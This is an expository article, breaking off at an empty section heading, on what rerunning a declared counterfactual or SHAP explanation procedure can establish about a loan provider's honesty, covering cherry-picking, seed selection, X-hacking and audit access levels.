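# Reproducibility and completeness of disclosure: what checking a declared explanation procedure can and cannot establish

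## What is a declared explanation procedure, and why can it give many answers?

Banks, employers and public bodies use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place. Many of these models are too complex for anyone to see directly why a particular applicant failed. The organisation therefore runs a second program, an explanation method, which probes the finished model and produces a reason that people can follow. A declared explanation procedure is the organisation's own account of how it got from the decision to that reason. It states which model the organisation used, which explanation method and settings it applied, and how it chose one explanation when there were several. An outside party can repeat these steps and compare the result with the explanation the organisation reported. Even a fully specified procedure can produce many different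 correct explanations of the same decision.

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) call the entity that supplies an explanation the explanation provider and the person who asks for it the explanation recipient. When a bank refuses a loan, the bank is the provider and the applicant is the recipient. An auditor is an outside party that checks the explanations, sometimes on the applicant's behalf.

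Whether these parties want the same thing matters a good deal. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own company's model, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. Its recurring adversarial example is a refused loan. The applicant may want to contest the decision as discriminatory, and the bank knows that its explanation could be used as evidence.

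### Bob's answer to Alice

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a fictional loan application. Bob runs a model that decides on applications using three features of the applicant: income, gender and years worked. The model turns Alice down and she asks why. Bob generates several explanations and gives her one: with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, she would have got the loan. Alice finds this reasonable. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds.

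Bob had another explanation. The model would have accepted Alice the first time if she had identified as male and everything else had stayed the same. Bob had also stated that he prefers explanations that change fewer features, so he should have reported the gender explanation, which changes one feature, ahead of the one about income and work, which changes two. He withheld it because it would have revealed that the decision depended on gender. Hinns and colleagues use the term cherry-picking for reporting a favourable explanation while withholding one that ranks higher under the agreed rule.

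Bob's advice worked, and nothing he told Alice was false, so checking whether the explanation she received was true would have revealed no errors.

### Counterfactual explanations and feature attribution

Both of Bob's explanations are counterfactual, meaning that each describes how the input would have to change for the model's decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a loan applicant with an annual income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have brought an offer. In their general definition, an explanation states that the model returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and all the rest had stayed constant. Ideally the change is as small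 as possible, which they describe using the philosophers' phrase "closest possible world".

Such an explanation concerns the model and need not reveal anything about the wider world. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that asking why a system denied someone credit is different from asking why that person is not creditworthy. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) stress in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* that counterfactuals are always truthful about the model, because they give its direct output on a changed input. Anyone who can query the model can confirm a counterfactual by entering the changed values.

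"As small as possible" needs a yardstick, and researchers commonly use three:

- Proximity is the distance between the original input and the changed one.
- Sparsity concerns the number of features that change; fewer is better.
- Plausibility is the extent to which the changed input resembles a realistic case, which researchers often approximate by its fit with the available data.

These measures can favour different explanations. Hinns and colleagues give a toy case of a 25-year-old with an income of €25,000 and three counterfactuals: an income of €65,000 at age 35, an income of €80,000 at age 60, and an unchanged income at age 70. Sparsity favours the last because it changes only age, though it is useless as advice to a 25-year-old. Computing proximity requires putting euros and years on a common scale. If both features are scaled to run from 0 to 1 across the four points, the straight-line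 distances are about 0.76, 1.27 and 1.00, so proximity favours the first.

The scaling is a choice. Mothilal and colleagues divide each difference in a numerical feature by a measure of that feature's typical spread in the training data. For categorical features, such as type of education, they count any change as 1 and no change as 0. They acknowledge that gaining a degree is harder than most other categorical changes, but they found no clear way to express that difficulty as a distance. Two providers who both declare "proximity" may rank the same candidates differently because they scale the features differently.

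The main alternative to a counterfactual is feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the responsibility for a prediction, for example by assigning most of a refusal to low income. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates many altered versions of the input, records how the model responds to them, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients serve as the shares. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) compares the input with cases from a reference population and divides the difference in the prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players. Because LIME and many approximate versions of SHAP sample at random, repeated runs can give different explanations. Martens and colleagues give the example of an approximate SHAP explanation whose set of important features changes on a second run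 with a different random start.

Explanation methods vary widely in practice. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners for *Position*, a paper on the foundations of explainability research. Feature attribution was the most popular class of method, used by 70.6%, but their answers covered 16 different techniques within that class. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The sample is small, but the respondents have direct experience with these tools.

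### What a specification contains

Hinns and colleagues use the term "explanation specification" for the whole procedure that produces an explanation. It consists of the models, the explanation methods with their settings, and the ranking rule.

Often there is only one model, but a provider may have trained several. Training usually involves random choices, which depend on a number called the seed. The same training code can produce a slightly different model when the seed changes. Running it again with the same seed, and everything else equal, produces exactly the same model.

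The methods have their own settings, which for a counterfactual method include the features it may change, the range of values it may try and the amount of computation it may use. Hinns and colleagues also treat each seed as a separate method, so that every method returns exactly one explanation for a given model and applicant. A provider who names a randomised method but no seed has therefore declared a very large family of methods.

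The ranking rule decides which candidate counts as best. It consists of a utility function, which scores each candidate, and a tie-break for equal scores. Bob's stated utility function was sparsity, which produces ties easily because it only counts how many features changed. If changing income alone had also reversed the decision on Alice, Bob's rule would have needed a tie-break to choose between income and gender.

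The admissible explanation space is the set of all explanations that the allowed models and methods can produce for one input. One model and one method with ten seeds give at most ten explanations, and five models would give at most fifty. The declared procedure is the specification the provider states, which may differ from the one the provider used.

### How DiCE random searches

DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, is the software library that Mothilal and colleagues released with their paper. Its user guide, *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model*, lists one simple search method as "independent random sampling of features". Hinns and colleagues call this method DiCE random and use it in most of their experiments. They describe it as swapping one randomly chosen feature value, then two, and so on, until a change flips the decision.

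The published DiCE source code follows this outline with some differences that affect the answer. With its default settings it proceeds as follows:

1. The program makes 1,000 copies of the applicant's record. For each copy it also draws a random replacement value for every feature that it may change, from that feature's permitted range.
2. In each copy it picks one feature at random and inserts the replacement value.
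3. The model scores all the copies. The program collects those that flip the decision in a pool and removes duplicates.
4. The program again picks a feature at random in each copy and inserts the replacement, so that up to two features now differ from the original. The model scores the copies again and the pool grows.
5. After this second round the program stops if the pool holds as many explanations as the user requested. Otherwise it goes on to a third change, a fourth, and so on.
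6. If the pool holds more explanations than requested, the program draws the required number at random. A further step then tries to make the changes to numerical features sparser.

Hinns and colleagues say the replacement values come from other people in the training data, but the code draws them from a range, which by default is the range found in those data. More importantly, the code always completes two rounds and then draws at random from the pool, so it can return a two-feature change when changing one feature would have been enough.

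Alice's record shows how easily this can happen. Suppose Bob had run the code on her three features and requested one explanation. In the first round, about a third of the copies would have had gender as the feature to change, and about half of these would have been assigned "male". About 170 copies would therefore have had just the one change that reverses the decision. Those copies are identical, so the program keeps only one. Copies that combine "male" with a random income or number of years differ from one another, so each one that the model accepts stays in the pool. At the final draw, the gender-only explanation could be one entry among a hundred or more. The last step might still remove some unnecessary changes, but an honest Bob could easily have ended up with an answer other than the simplest one.

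The seed determines all of these random choices. A different seed changes the replacement values the copies receive, which features change first, the members of the pool, and which member is finally drawn. The seed is optional in the code, so a user who does not set one will ordinarily get new random choices on every run. As Goethals and colleagues note, a dishonest provider can therefore rerun the program until they like the result.

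### Why valid explanations disagree when nobody cheats

Besides randomness, answers differ because most counterfactual methods use shortcuts to explore only a small portion of the possible answers, since checking every combination of feature values would take far too long. Methods also search for different things, such as the nearest alternative or a realistic one. Goethals and colleagues applied ten counterfactual methods to one rejected applicant in a credit dataset. One method changed only the applicant's other investments, another changed only the entry for a bank account, a third changed all fourteen features, and one found no counterfactual.

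More computing power would not make the methods agree, because there is no agreed right answer for them to converge on. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision, even for an expert who can inspect every part of it. An explanation summarises the model's behaviour around one input, and people can reasonably summarise it in several ways. Even for counterfactual explanations alone, Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, derive five fundamentally different types from different sets of formal requirements.

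This variety can help the recipient. Wachter and colleagues suggest that several diverse counterfactuals will often inform people better than the single closest one, since an applicant may be able to change her job but not her income, or the reverse. Mothilal and colleagues built DiCE to generate such sets. But when a provider with something to hide reports one explanation out of many, the same variety makes an unusual choice look ordinary.

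Much of the research on this problem uses the Adult income dataset, a public set of US census records in the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Each record lists a person's features, such as age, education, occupation, marital status and sex, and a model predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The prediction stands in for a decision such as whether to grant a loan. In a typical case from *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024), the model places one person below the threshold and five DiCE counterfactuals for that person above it. The dataset suits the study of cherry-picking because it contains features that a provider might want to hide. For example, Hinns and colleagues let their fictional provider conceal counterfactuals that change sex, relationship or marital status.

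### What the auditor can see

How much an auditor can check such a provider depends on what the provider discloses. Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Under full procedural access, the auditor has the whole declared procedure, including code, models, settings, seeds and ranking rule, and can rerun it. Under partial procedural access, some of this is missing, such as the seeds of the counterfactual search or the model itself. Under explanation-only access, the auditor has only the reported explanations, as might happen when rejected applicants pool the answers they received.

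## What does rerunning the procedure prove, and what does it leave open?

Suppose Bob gives an auditor full procedural access. The auditor runs the program on Alice's record with the declared seed and gets the same explanation Bob gave her. The auditor now knows that the declared procedure can produce this explanation, but can't tell from the rerun whether Bob ran the program once or ran it a thousand times and declared the seed of the run he liked best.

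### Existence and completeness

A successful rerun shows that at least one run allowed by the declared procedure yields the reported explanation. Disclosure is complete only if the report includes every run, model, method and ranking rule the provider considered, so one omitted run makes it incomplete. An auditor who repeats the reported runs, however often, learns nothing about unreported ones. Hinns and colleagues likewise hold that rerunning can confirm conformance, the agreement between a reported explanation and the declared procedure, but cannot establish completeness.

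Even the existence claim means only that the declared program could have produced the explanation. The rerun would succeed even if Bob had used another program to find the explanation about income and years worked, then searched for a seed with which the declared program gives the same answer.

All this assumes that rerunning a computation gives exactly the same result, which is true only under the right conditions. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports a test of this with AI agents. Two fresh runs with the same seed agreed exactly. The researchers also saved runs partway through, restored identical copies in a newly seeded process and let them continue. Five such copies agreed with one another in all 24 test cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 in one comparison and in 20 in another, because restoring them had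 restarted the sequence of random numbers. An auditor therefore needs to know when the provider set the seed as well as its value. If a bank sets the seed once and then explains 500 refusals in a row, the explanation for the 300th applicant may depend on the 299 before it, and an honest bank could fail a check that reruns only that explanation from the seed.

Scientists have had a similar debate about their own published analyses. Peng and Hicks (2020), in *Reproducible Research*, point out that someone who runs code without looking at it learns very little from seeing the expected output. They describe a 2006 study, since retracted, that claimed to predict from genetic data which patients would respond to chemotherapy. Three outside investigators, Keith Baggerly, Kevin Coombes and Jing Wang, could reproduce its results only by deliberately inserting errors into the analysis code. Although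 the analysis was wrong, reconstructing it was worthwhile because it showed what the mistakes were. An auditor of explanations may likewise learn more from reading the declared code than from seeing the output match, since the code might contain a list of features that the search is not allowed to change.

### Why success leaves the odds unchanged

Under the rule given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, evidence supports one hypothesis over another if and only if it is more probable under the first than under the second, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is.

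Bob may have run the program once and reported the result, or run it a thousand times and reported his favourite. In both cases, the declared seed belongs to a real run that produced the reported explanation, so the rerun succeeds with probability 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and an auditor who thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance Bob had picked his favourite from many runs should still think so afterwards.

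Classical statisticians reject this law, according to the encyclopedia page, but their own standards lead to the same conclusion. They would ask how often the test catches a selective provider, and it never does, because it passes honest and selective providers alike.

A successful rerun is good evidence against careless invention, because if Bob had made up an explanation and named a seed at random, the output would rarely match. A failed rerun shows that something in the declaration is wrong or missing. Bob's willingness to be audited is weak evidence that he disclosed everything, since a selective provider who declares a working seed would also pass. The seed's value is weak evidence too, because Bob can confine his search to the numbers from 1 to 50 and declare a seed such as 7, which may look less hand-picked than 738,214.

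### How many runs selection takes

Selection need not take much effort. Suppose a share p of all runs gives an explanation that hides the sensitive feature, and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs include at least one such explanation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the probability p that a run hides the feature is 10%, twenty runs give an 88% chance of at least one explanation that hides it, and fifty runs give a chance of over 99%. If p is 1%, a provider needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance. Rerunning is useless to the provider only when p is zero, and the provider would then have to change the method, the model or the ranking rule.

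The content of an explanation can be evidence that the provider picked among runs, even though the rerun is not. With p at 10%, an honest provider who runs the program once reports an explanation without gender 10% of the time, while a provider who picks from twenty runs can do so 88% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 8.8, so seeing such an explanation would raise an auditor's suspicion from 30% to 79%. But the auditor needs to know p to calculate this, and finding p means running the program with many other seeds. The evidence is also weak when most runs omit gender. If 90% do, the ratio cannot exceed 1.11.

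Researchers who build models face the same temptation, and in their case the gain can be measured. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of evaluation errors across benchmark datasets, compares the best score over several seeds with the average score. The score is AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 1,965 datasets, choosing the best seed raised the AUC of random forests, which involve random choices in training, by 0.012 with 5 seeds and by 0.026 with 100. It made no difference for logistic regression, which gave the same result with every seed.

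Trying twenty times as many seeds only about doubled the gain for random forests. Hiding a feature is easier in this respect than raising a score, because the provider needs only one run without the feature and gains nothing from a more extreme one.

*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) uses the term "seed hacking" for choosing a few good seeds to make a method look better than it is. To simulate this, the researchers drew 10 of 500 runs at random and kept the best three, as a dishonest researcher might. They repeated this a thousand times to count how often statistical tests would find an improvement that did not exist. Each chosen run was real, and anyone with its seed could repeat it.

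### The formal definition of cherry-picking

Whether Bob did anything wrong depends on which explanation he should have reported. Hinns and colleagues settle this in their Definition 3.1, which has the following parts for an applicant x:

- F is the set of trained models considered.
- A is the set of explanation methods considered, and a_f(x) is the explanation that method a returns for model f.
- E(x) = { a_f(x) : f in F, a in A } is the admissible explanation space.
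- u(x, e) is the utility of explanation e.
- rank is an ordering of E(x) without ties, in which a higher utility always means a better place.

An explanation e in E(x) counts as cherry-picked if rank(e) > 1, meaning that it is not the top-ranked explanation. Hinns and colleagues assume that the specification is sound and that the provider fixes it independently of the resulting explanations.

The result depends on what F and A include. If Bob declares one model, one method and one seed, the declared space contains a single explanation, which ranks first because it is the only one. He passes no matter how many other seeds he tried. The definition avoids this by including every model and method *considered*, so all of Bob's thousand runs belong to the space. But then an auditor can apply it only with a complete record of what Bob considered, which a rerun does not provide. Hinns and colleagues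 accept this and do not present the definition as a test an auditor could carry out directly.

The ordering does not allow ties, so when two explanations share the top utility, a tie-break ranks one of them second. A provider who reports that one has cherry-picked according to the formula. Hinns and colleagues say that ties by themselves do not imply cherry-picking, since any tie-break is arbitrary, but they treat frequent ties as a warning that the ranking rule is too coarse. It would be more reasonable to call it cherry-picking only when the withheld explanation has strictly higher utility than the reported one.

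### A ranking rule chosen after the results

Hinns and colleagues illustrate the definition with a refused applicant, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The example has five candidate counterfactuals. They could be ranked by sparsity, with ties broken by candidate number. They could also be ranked by distance, with income and age scaled to run from 0 to 1 across the applicant and the five candidates, and a change of gender or employment counted as 1.

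| Candidate | Income | Gender | Employment | Age | Features changed | Rank by sparsity | Distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | €28,000 | M | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| e2 | €30,000 | F | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| e3 | €26,000 | F | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| e4 | €35,000 | M | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| e5 | €30,000 | M | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

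Under sparsity, the provider should report e1, which changes income and gender. Hinns and colleagues write that a provider who does not want to reveal that gender matters picks e4, but this is a slip, since e4 changes gender too. Only e2 and e3 leave gender unchanged, and the paper's next example uses those two. A provider who reports e3 under the sparsity rule has cherry-picked, because e3 ranks third.

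The provider can fix this by declaring the distance rule instead. The scaled changes in e3 are 0.1 for income, 1 for employment and 0.2 for age, so its distance is √(0.01 + 1 + 0.04) = 1.025. In e1 they are 0.3 for income and 1 for gender, which gives √(0.09 + 1) = 1.044, so e3 now comes first. An auditor who recomputes all five distances will find every figure correct and e3 at the top, but would get the same results whether the provider chose the rule a year before seeing the table or a minute after.

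Distance is also a reasonable rule. e3 (€1,000 more income, a permanent job and one more year of age) is arguably the more helpful answer, so the switch is hard to challenge on its merits.

The provider needs very little freedom to do it. In e2 the income and age are further from the applicant's than in e3, and everything else is equal. In the same way, e4 is further away than e1, and e5 adds a change of gender to e2. No distance rule under which every change adds distance can therefore put e2, e4 or e5 first. The choice among such rules only determines whether e1 or e3 comes first, and so whether the applicant hears about gender.

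The scaling determines whether e1 or e3 wins, because both change exactly one of the two categorical features and only the income and age terms can separate them. e3 wins as long as the range of incomes in euros is less than about 2,828 times the range of ages in years. In the example the ranges are €10,000 and 5 years, a ratio of 2,000. If the provider had left e2 and e5 out of the disclosed set, the ages would have run only from 30 to 32, the ratio would have been 5,000, and e1 would have won by 1.04 to 1.12. So the provider's choice of which candidates to disclose can change the winner even when it applies the declared rule correctly. Scaling by the bank's whole customer base would not remove the problem. With ages spread over 50 years, e3 wins if incomes span less than about €141,000, and a single very high earner could make e1 win instead.

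Hinns and colleagues use the term "omittance" for this kind of concealment, in which the provider leaves parts of the true specification out of the declared one. Here the provider omits a ranking rule. Providers can also omit seeds, models or whole methods, and an auditor who reruns only what the provider declared will miss all of these omissions.

The two examples also show that the definition is ambiguous. Hinns and colleagues introduce it in terms of the *stated* ranking, but in the example with the changed rule they judge the provider by the *true* utility, the one the provider actually optimised for. Neither standard is enough on its own. Under the stated rule, the provider who switches to distance has done nothing wrong. If the true rule is whatever guided the choice, it must have included a preference for avoiding gender, so e3 ranks first under that rule too and the provider is again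 innocent. The provider is at fault only when judged by a rule it had agreed to or announced before seeing the candidates. Bob's case is clear because he had told others that he preferred fewer changes.

### Five properties of a reported explanation

A report can be correct in one respect and deficient in another, so the table below lists five properties separately and applies them to a provider who agreed on sparsity, saw the five candidates, and then reported e3 and declared distance as the rule.

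| Property | What it requires | The report of e3 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The explanation agrees with the declared procedure | Holds: e3 ranks first by distance |
| Completeness of disclosure | The report includes every run, model, method and ranking rule considered | Fails: sparsity is missing |
| Representativeness | The explanation is typical of the runs performed | Unknown: two of the five candidates avoid gender, but nobody has said how often runs produced each one |
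| Soundness of the specification | The procedure suits its purpose | Debatable: distance is a standard measure, but the scaling decides the winner |
| Faithfulness to the model | The explanation describes the model's behaviour correctly | Holds: the model accepts an applicant with e3's values |

All five candidates are faithful, since the model accepts each of them. Faithfulness is harder to assess when an explanation assigns importance to several factors. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a study of explanations that language models give for their answers, compares the importance reported for each factor with the effect of changing that factor. The typical failures are suppression, where the explanation understates a factor that matters, and inflation, where it overstates one. A provider can produce a similar effect to suppression using only true counterfactuals,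 as Bob did.

Testing whether a result is representative requires rerunning the procedure with different seeds. *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), which deals with another family of randomised programs, distinguishes random factors, whose values an experiment samples, from fixed factors, whose values the experimenter chooses. A conclusion applies to a whole range of values of a random factor, but the evidence supports it only for the chosen value of a fixed factor. Declaring a single seed turns the seed from a random factor into a fixed one, so reusing it shows that the original result is obtainable but not whether it is robust.

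The variation can come from the explanation method or from the model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that when the model and input are fixed, differences between SHAP attributions come from the method's sampling. If someone retrains the model, the attributions may differ because the new model behaves differently. An auditor who changes the method's seed and the model's seed at once cannot tell which change caused the difference.

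*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), a study of how randomness produces equally good models that disagree, recommends reporting a measure of spread with any averaged attribution. One option is to state how often each feature appears among the most important ones across models. The paper also recommends treating cases with substantial disagreement as uncertain rather than presenting a single unqualified explanation for them. Alice would have learned far more from a report that gender appeared in nine of ten explanations than from any one of the ten.

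A procedure can have every other property and still be unsound. Suppose a bank publishes a rule that its counterfactual search may never change an applicant's gender. It runs the search once per applicant, with a seed fixed in advance, and reports every result. The reports are conformant, complete, representative of the bank's runs and faithful to the model, yet no applicant learns from them that gender affected the decision. An auditor would find nothing hidden, so any objection has to be to the rule itself. Hinns and colleagues leave soundness largely to domain experts because it depends on the task.

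### Intent and typicality

Definition 3.1 does not refer to intent. Suppose Bob's declared method allows any seed, and he runs it once and reports the result. Another seed would probably have given an explanation with higher utility, so his report counts as cherry-picked even though he did not choose among results. Such cases are common with DiCE random, because it can return a change to two features when changing one would be enough.

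People can also select results without meaning to. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a study of how random seeds affect image-recognition models, suggests that many published results are overstated because of such selection. Researchers adjust their programs by trial and error, and reviewers prefer papers with impressive scores, so lucky seeds are more likely to reach publication even if nobody looks for them. A bank's staff could do the same if they reran the program whenever an explanation looked odd and explanations that mention gender looked odd to them.

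There is a case for leaving intent out of the definition of "cherry-picked", because an auditor can compare utilities but cannot observe motives, and Alice loses the same information whether Bob hid it or never looked. But the term sounds like an accusation, and without intent it also covers honest single runs. Calling those runs suboptimal and keeping "cherry-picked" for providers who already had the better explanation would be closer to ordinary usage. It would also match the story of Bob, who generated the gender explanation before withholding it.

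The definition also does not address whether the reported explanation is typical. Suppose a bank declares that it runs its program with seeds 1 to 10 and reports the explanation with the highest utility. If it does exactly that, its report is honest, conformant and complete. But the explanation is unrepresentative, because the best of ten independent runs falls on average at about the 91st percentile of all runs (10/11) and has a 99.9% chance of lying above the median (1 − (1/2)¹⁰).

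*MithraDetective* (Nagafuchi, Lin and colleagues, 2020) takes a different approach to cherry-picking in trends drawn from data over time. It scores how well the full data support a reported trend and can suggest better-supported alternatives. A low score means that the trend rests on an unusual selection of the data. For explanations, the score might be the share of runs that point to the same features.

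The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose nine of a bank's ten runs change only gender, and one makes a small change to income alone. A distance rule that counts a change of gender as 1 ranks the income explanation first. If the bank reports the income explanation, it has not cherry-picked under Definition 3.1, even though only one run in ten supports that explanation. If it reports the gender explanation, it has cherry-picked under the same definition, even though nine runs in ten agree and the applicant has learned what she most needed to know.

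The better verdict depends on what the recipient wants to find out. An applicant who wants the easiest route to a loan should get the top-ranked explanation, and it does not matter to her that most runs missed it. Someone who suspects discrimination needs to know how often gender came up. The bank could serve both by reporting the income explanation and adding that nine of its ten runs changed gender. The auditor could confirm that count by running seeds 1 to 10, but would still have to take the bank's word that it chose those seeds before seeing the results.

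## How far can a provider steer an explanation by choosing among runs?

How much a provider gains by trying alternatives depends on how far the alternatives differ. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) measures this for the choice of model. X-hacking is the paper's name for searching through models until one gives a desired explanation while still predicting well. The name comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports one with a statistically significant result.

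### Choosing among equally accurate models

Several models can predict the same outcome about equally well while relying on different features. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set. Each model in the set is easy to defend because it is about as accurate as the others.

Sharma and colleagues used 23 public datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. For each dataset, they trained a baseline random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, with default settings. They identified its most important feature as the one with the largest average absolute SHAP value over 100 test cases. Next, they spent one hour running a program that automatically builds and tunes models to maximize accuracy alone. They defined the Rashomon set as all the resulting models at least as accurate as the baseline, but their main comparison included only the more accurate ones. They measured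 the share of these better models in which the baseline's top feature had dropped out of the top three.

For about a third of the datasets, the hour produced no more accurate model in which the feature had dropped out. For a similar share, the feature had dropped out of almost every more accurate model. On this second group of datasets, an analyst who adopts a more accurate model will usually report different top features from the baseline's, even without choosing the model for its explanation. A provider who prefers the baseline's explanation can keep the random forest, although it is less accurate, and few people would question the choice.

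The direction of an effect can change too. On a heart disease dataset, the three most important features mostly kept their importance. But in several models that were more accurate than the baseline, greater height lowered the predicted risk, while in the baseline and other models it raised the predicted risk or made no difference. An analyst could publish any of these results as the effect of height.

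In these tests the program ignored SHAP while it searched, and the researchers looked at the explanations afterwards. They also built a directed search, designed to raise accuracy while reducing the importance of a chosen feature. On 15 of the 23 datasets, it found in less than an hour a sufficiently accurate model with the baseline's top feature outside the top three. It took less than six minutes on 14 of those, and the median time for all 15 was 47 seconds. Two of the 15 datasets concern credit decisions; one took a little over two minutes and the other took 55 minutes. The heart disease dataset took 24 seconds, although the undirected search had suggested that its top feature would be hard to displace. The researchers used up to 292 processors on a computing cluster, so a small firm would need longer.

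In a twelve-hour test, Sharma and colleagues took the four most important features of each dataset, 92 in all, and tried to make each one as unimportant as possible. For most features, a search guided by its earlier results was about three times as fast as random search. Neither search found a "defensible" model for 20 of the 92, and they conclude that these features resist X-hacking. They call any model "defensible" if it is accurate enough. For some of the 20, the searches may have failed because they found no model as accurate as the baseline, which would be little evidence that the feature was indispensable.

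The experiments also used the same seed throughout, so they measure the effect of changing the model, not of repeating a run. They cover only a model's overall behaviour. Sharma and colleagues point out that an adversary could search for a model in which a protected characteristic has almost no influence on one credit applicant's result, but they did not measure how easy this is. It may be harder than changing overall behaviour, because equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. If a bank has already refused Alice, it can use a second model to explain the refusal only if that model also refuses her. A provider therefore has the most freedom to choose among models before it puts one into service.

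### Why redundant features can trade places

The main reason for the difference between datasets, according to Sharma and colleagues, is redundancy, meaning that several features carry the same information. A simplified version of one of their simulations shows how this works. Suppose the outcome to be predicted is 3a + 4b, and feature b is always exactly twice feature a. Four models then give identical predictions in every case:

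- 3a + 4b
- 11a
- 5.5b
- 6b − a

In a linear model like these, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the feature's value minus its average. Feature a therefore has all the responsibility under 11a and none under 5.5b. Under 3a + 4b, features a and b share it in the ratio 3 to 8. Under 6b − a, feature a even appears to lower the outcome. The four models are equally accurate, so accuracy is no reason to prefer any of them.

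This changes when each feature also carries some information of its own. If a varies in ways that b does not, a model that uses only b misses part of a's contribution and predicts less well. In the simulations, moving responsibility from one feature to the other reduced accuracy only slightly when the features had little independent variation, and much more when they had a lot.

Sensitive features are often redundant in this way. In the Adult income data, an entry of "husband" or "wife" under relationship practically reveals the person's sex, so a model could use relationship and hardly need sex at all. Its SHAP values would then show a small share for sex, which would correctly describe the model.

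Sharma and colleagues claim that if all features were independent, nobody could manipulate SHAP values without changing the accuracy. This seems too strong. Accuracy measures only how often a model is right, so two models can be equally accurate while making different mistakes for different reasons. The provider also only needs to match the baseline. If the best available model is right 90% of the time and the baseline 85%, the provider can give up five percentage points of accuracy for a more convenient explanation and still have a defensible model.

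### Where else a provider can intervene

Goethals and colleagues describe six ways a provider can influence an explanation. Before the explanation method runs, the provider can change the training data, the model, or the data about the case to be explained. Without changing the model or the data, the provider can also switch to another explanation technique, change the technique's settings, or rerun a technique that involves chance.

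Tampering with the model or data can change an explanation much more than choosing among runs can. Goethals and colleagues cite research in which a biased model kept making biased predictions while its LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless. They also cite research in which nearly invisible changes to an image drastically altered the explanation of its classification. Both methods require control over the model or the input, which the provider may not have. Changing the technique, its settings or the seed requires only the ability to run the explanation software, and the resulting explanation is still technically correct.

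A provider who gives one applicant a counterfactual and the next a list of feature shares risks attracting attention, because the format changes. Switching between counterfactual methods avoids this problem, because recipients see the same kind of sentence either way.

### Switching between counterfactual methods

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much freedom such a switch gives. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets and explained 200 cases per model with 12 methods, which gave 192,000 explanations. Ten of the methods produce counterfactuals, and the other two are SHAP and Anchors. Anchors gives conditions under which the decision would stay the same even if the other features changed. They left out LIME because its explanations are unstable.

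They used two measures. Feature exclusion is the share of features missing from at least one of the available explanations. A provider could avoid any one of these features by choosing an explanation that omits it. Feature span is the share of features that appear in at least one explanation. With all ten counterfactual methods available, average exclusion was 99.6% for both kinds of model, and average span was 62.1% for random forests and 63.3% for neural networks.

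One example is a woman from the Adult dataset. Nine of the ten methods found a counterfactual that would move her above the income threshold. Two changed her sex, four others changed her race, and three changed neither. Two of those three changed only her capital gains. A provider who wanted to avoid changes to sex and race could choose any of the three without restricting the search.

Short explanations account for most of the 99.6% figure. A counterfactual that changes one feature out of fourteen leaves out the other thirteen, so even one method gets a high exclusion score if its explanations are short. For random forests, the method with the shortest explanations changed an average of 15.7% of the features, so it excluded 84.3% on its own. The other nine methods add about 15 percentage points. These are the points that matter to a dishonest provider, because they cover the features that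 the shortest explanation mentions. If the shortest explanation is that Alice's gender decided the matter, Bob needs another method to avoid telling her so.

Exclusion is also measured one feature at a time. A bank that wants to hide sex, relationship and marital status needs a single explanation that avoids all three, and the averages do not show how often such an explanation exists. On the other hand, Brughmans and colleagues varied only the method. A provider who also tried different seeds and settings would have more explanations to choose from.

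A provider can nearly always leave a feature out of an explanation but often cannot put a particular one in, which affects which aims it can achieve. Goethals and colleagues list three main motives for manipulation: avoiding liability, promoting the provider's beliefs and increasing profit. A bank worried about a discrimination claim needs to leave a feature out, whereas a provider seeking profit may need to put one in. In one of their examples, a rejected job applicant learns that knowing the programming language Python would have brought an interview, and sees an advertisement for a Python course next to the explanation. This works only if some available explanation mentions Python, and in the experiments about four features in ten appeared in none of the ten counterfactuals for a case.

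The averages again hide large differences between datasets. The span ranged from about 20% to 100%, and Brughmans and colleagues found no clear connection between the span and the number of features or the model's accuracy. The span was almost the same for random forests and neural networks. Methods that look for realistic counterfactuals gave a wider span than those that only look for small changes, largely because their explanations change more features at once.

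### Changing only the seed

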